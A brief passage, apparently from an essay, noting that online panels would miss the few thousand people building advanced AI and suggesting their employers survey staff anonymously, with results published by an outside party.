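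An online panel would include hardly any of the few thousand people who build the most advanced AI, whose opinions may matter most. Their employers could run the same experiment on staff, provided the answers were anonymous and somebody outside the company published the results.
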